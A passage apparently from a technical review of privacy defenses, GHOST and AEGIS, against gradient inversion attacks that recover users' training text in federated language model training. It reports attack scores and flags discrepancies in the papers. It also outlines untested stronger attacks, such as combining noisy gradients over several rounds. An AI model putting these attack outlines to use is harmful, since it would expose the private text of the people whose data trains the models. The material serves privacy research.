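| BERT, movie reviews (accuracy) | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| BERT, sentiment of tweets (accuracy) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2, Enron emails (perplexity) | 11.05 | 19.12 |
| Llama 2 7B, Enron emails (perplexity) | 3.42 | 5.64 |
| Llama 2 13B, news (perplexity) | 3.30 | 58.65 |

Feng and colleagues tested five attacks adapted to GHOST. They assumed that the attacker already had the whole substitute text and knew GHOST's settings, and could therefore list the possible originals of every token. Four of the attacks chose an original for each token separately, for example the one with the most similar embedding. The fifth trained a language model to translate the substitute text back into the original. The highest ROUGE-1 score across the five attacks was 0.29.

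A stronger attack, not among the five, seems possible because the client chooses substitutes that keep the model's internal vectors close to those of the original sentence. An attacker can compute these vectors for the substitute text and search the lists of possible originals for a fluent sentence that produces similar vectors.

### AEGIS: freezing and flooding

The most recent of these defenses, AEGIS from August 2026, combines freezing with noise. The client freezes all attention matrices. It keeps 30% of each used row in the embedding table's gradient and adds noise to every row, used or not. It also adds noise to the gradients of the feed-forward layers, because the first of these layers has the same outer-product structure as an attention matrix. The client sends the altered gradient and also trains on it.

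*DAGER* uses the gradient of the query matrix and never that of the embedding table. Kalikman and colleagues, three of whom also wrote *DAGER*, state the theorem for the query matrix too. *AEGIS* instead says that DAGER tests tokens against the gradient of the attention output matrix and combines the result with the embedding rows. The output matrix receives mixtures of value vectors, so a token's own vector wouldn't normally lie in the span of that matrix's gradient.

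The discrepancy doesn't weaken the defense, since AEGIS freezes the query matrices along with the others, but it does affect the measurements. With only the attention matrices frozen, the "DAGER" score on GPT-2 was 0.509, identical to the score for ranking the embedding rows by size, so the attack in that test was evidently using only those rows.

In the paper's detailed results, the full defense reduced DAGER's ROUGE-1 on nine decoders from nearly 1 in most tests to 0.02–0.09. The paper's text gives a maximum of 0.005, which contradicts those results, but by either figure the attack recovered almost nothing. Training steps took 10–22% longer, and the client sent less data because of the frozen matrices. GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 25.6 with the defense and 26.0 without it.

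The feed-forward noise in that last comparison has two settings. In the strict one, the client keeps none of the true gradient, so these layers receive pure noise and can't learn from the data. In the milder one, it keeps 30%. The researchers adapted the span test to the first feed-forward layer and tried it against the milder setting. On GPT-2, the test reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.265 with or without the extra noise, while on the larger GPT-2 XL the noise lowered the score from 0.292 to 0.036. The strict setting lowered the score to 0.02–0.03 on both models. The milder setting, which gave the good perplexity, therefore still leaks on GPT-2.

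Other adapted attacks targeted the second feed-forward layer, the normalization weights and a separate output layer. Without AEGIS, only the output layer leaked much, and AEGIS blocked that leak.

Gradient matching still partly worked. The ROUGE-1 score of the attack from *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* fell from 0.53 to 0.46 on Wikipedia text and from 0.66 to 0.28 on movie reviews. On dialogues it rose from 0.39 to 0.53, which shows that these scores are unreliable, since each is an average over only three to five sentences.

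The tests also leave out an observer who combines several rounds. In GPT-2, the noise in a row of the embedding table is about 90 times as long as what remains of a typical true row. But an observer can guess a complete sentence, calculate all its rows and compare them together with the observed ones. For a sentence of 25 different tokens, a correct guess would stand out by about 1.5 standard deviations, too little to be sure. If the client trained on the same sentence in eight rounds with fresh noise each time, it would stand out by about 4.2. DP-SGD accounts for such repetition by adding up the privacy loss over all rounds. AEGIS has no formal guarantee of this kind and lists averaging over rounds as an attack it hasn't evaluated.
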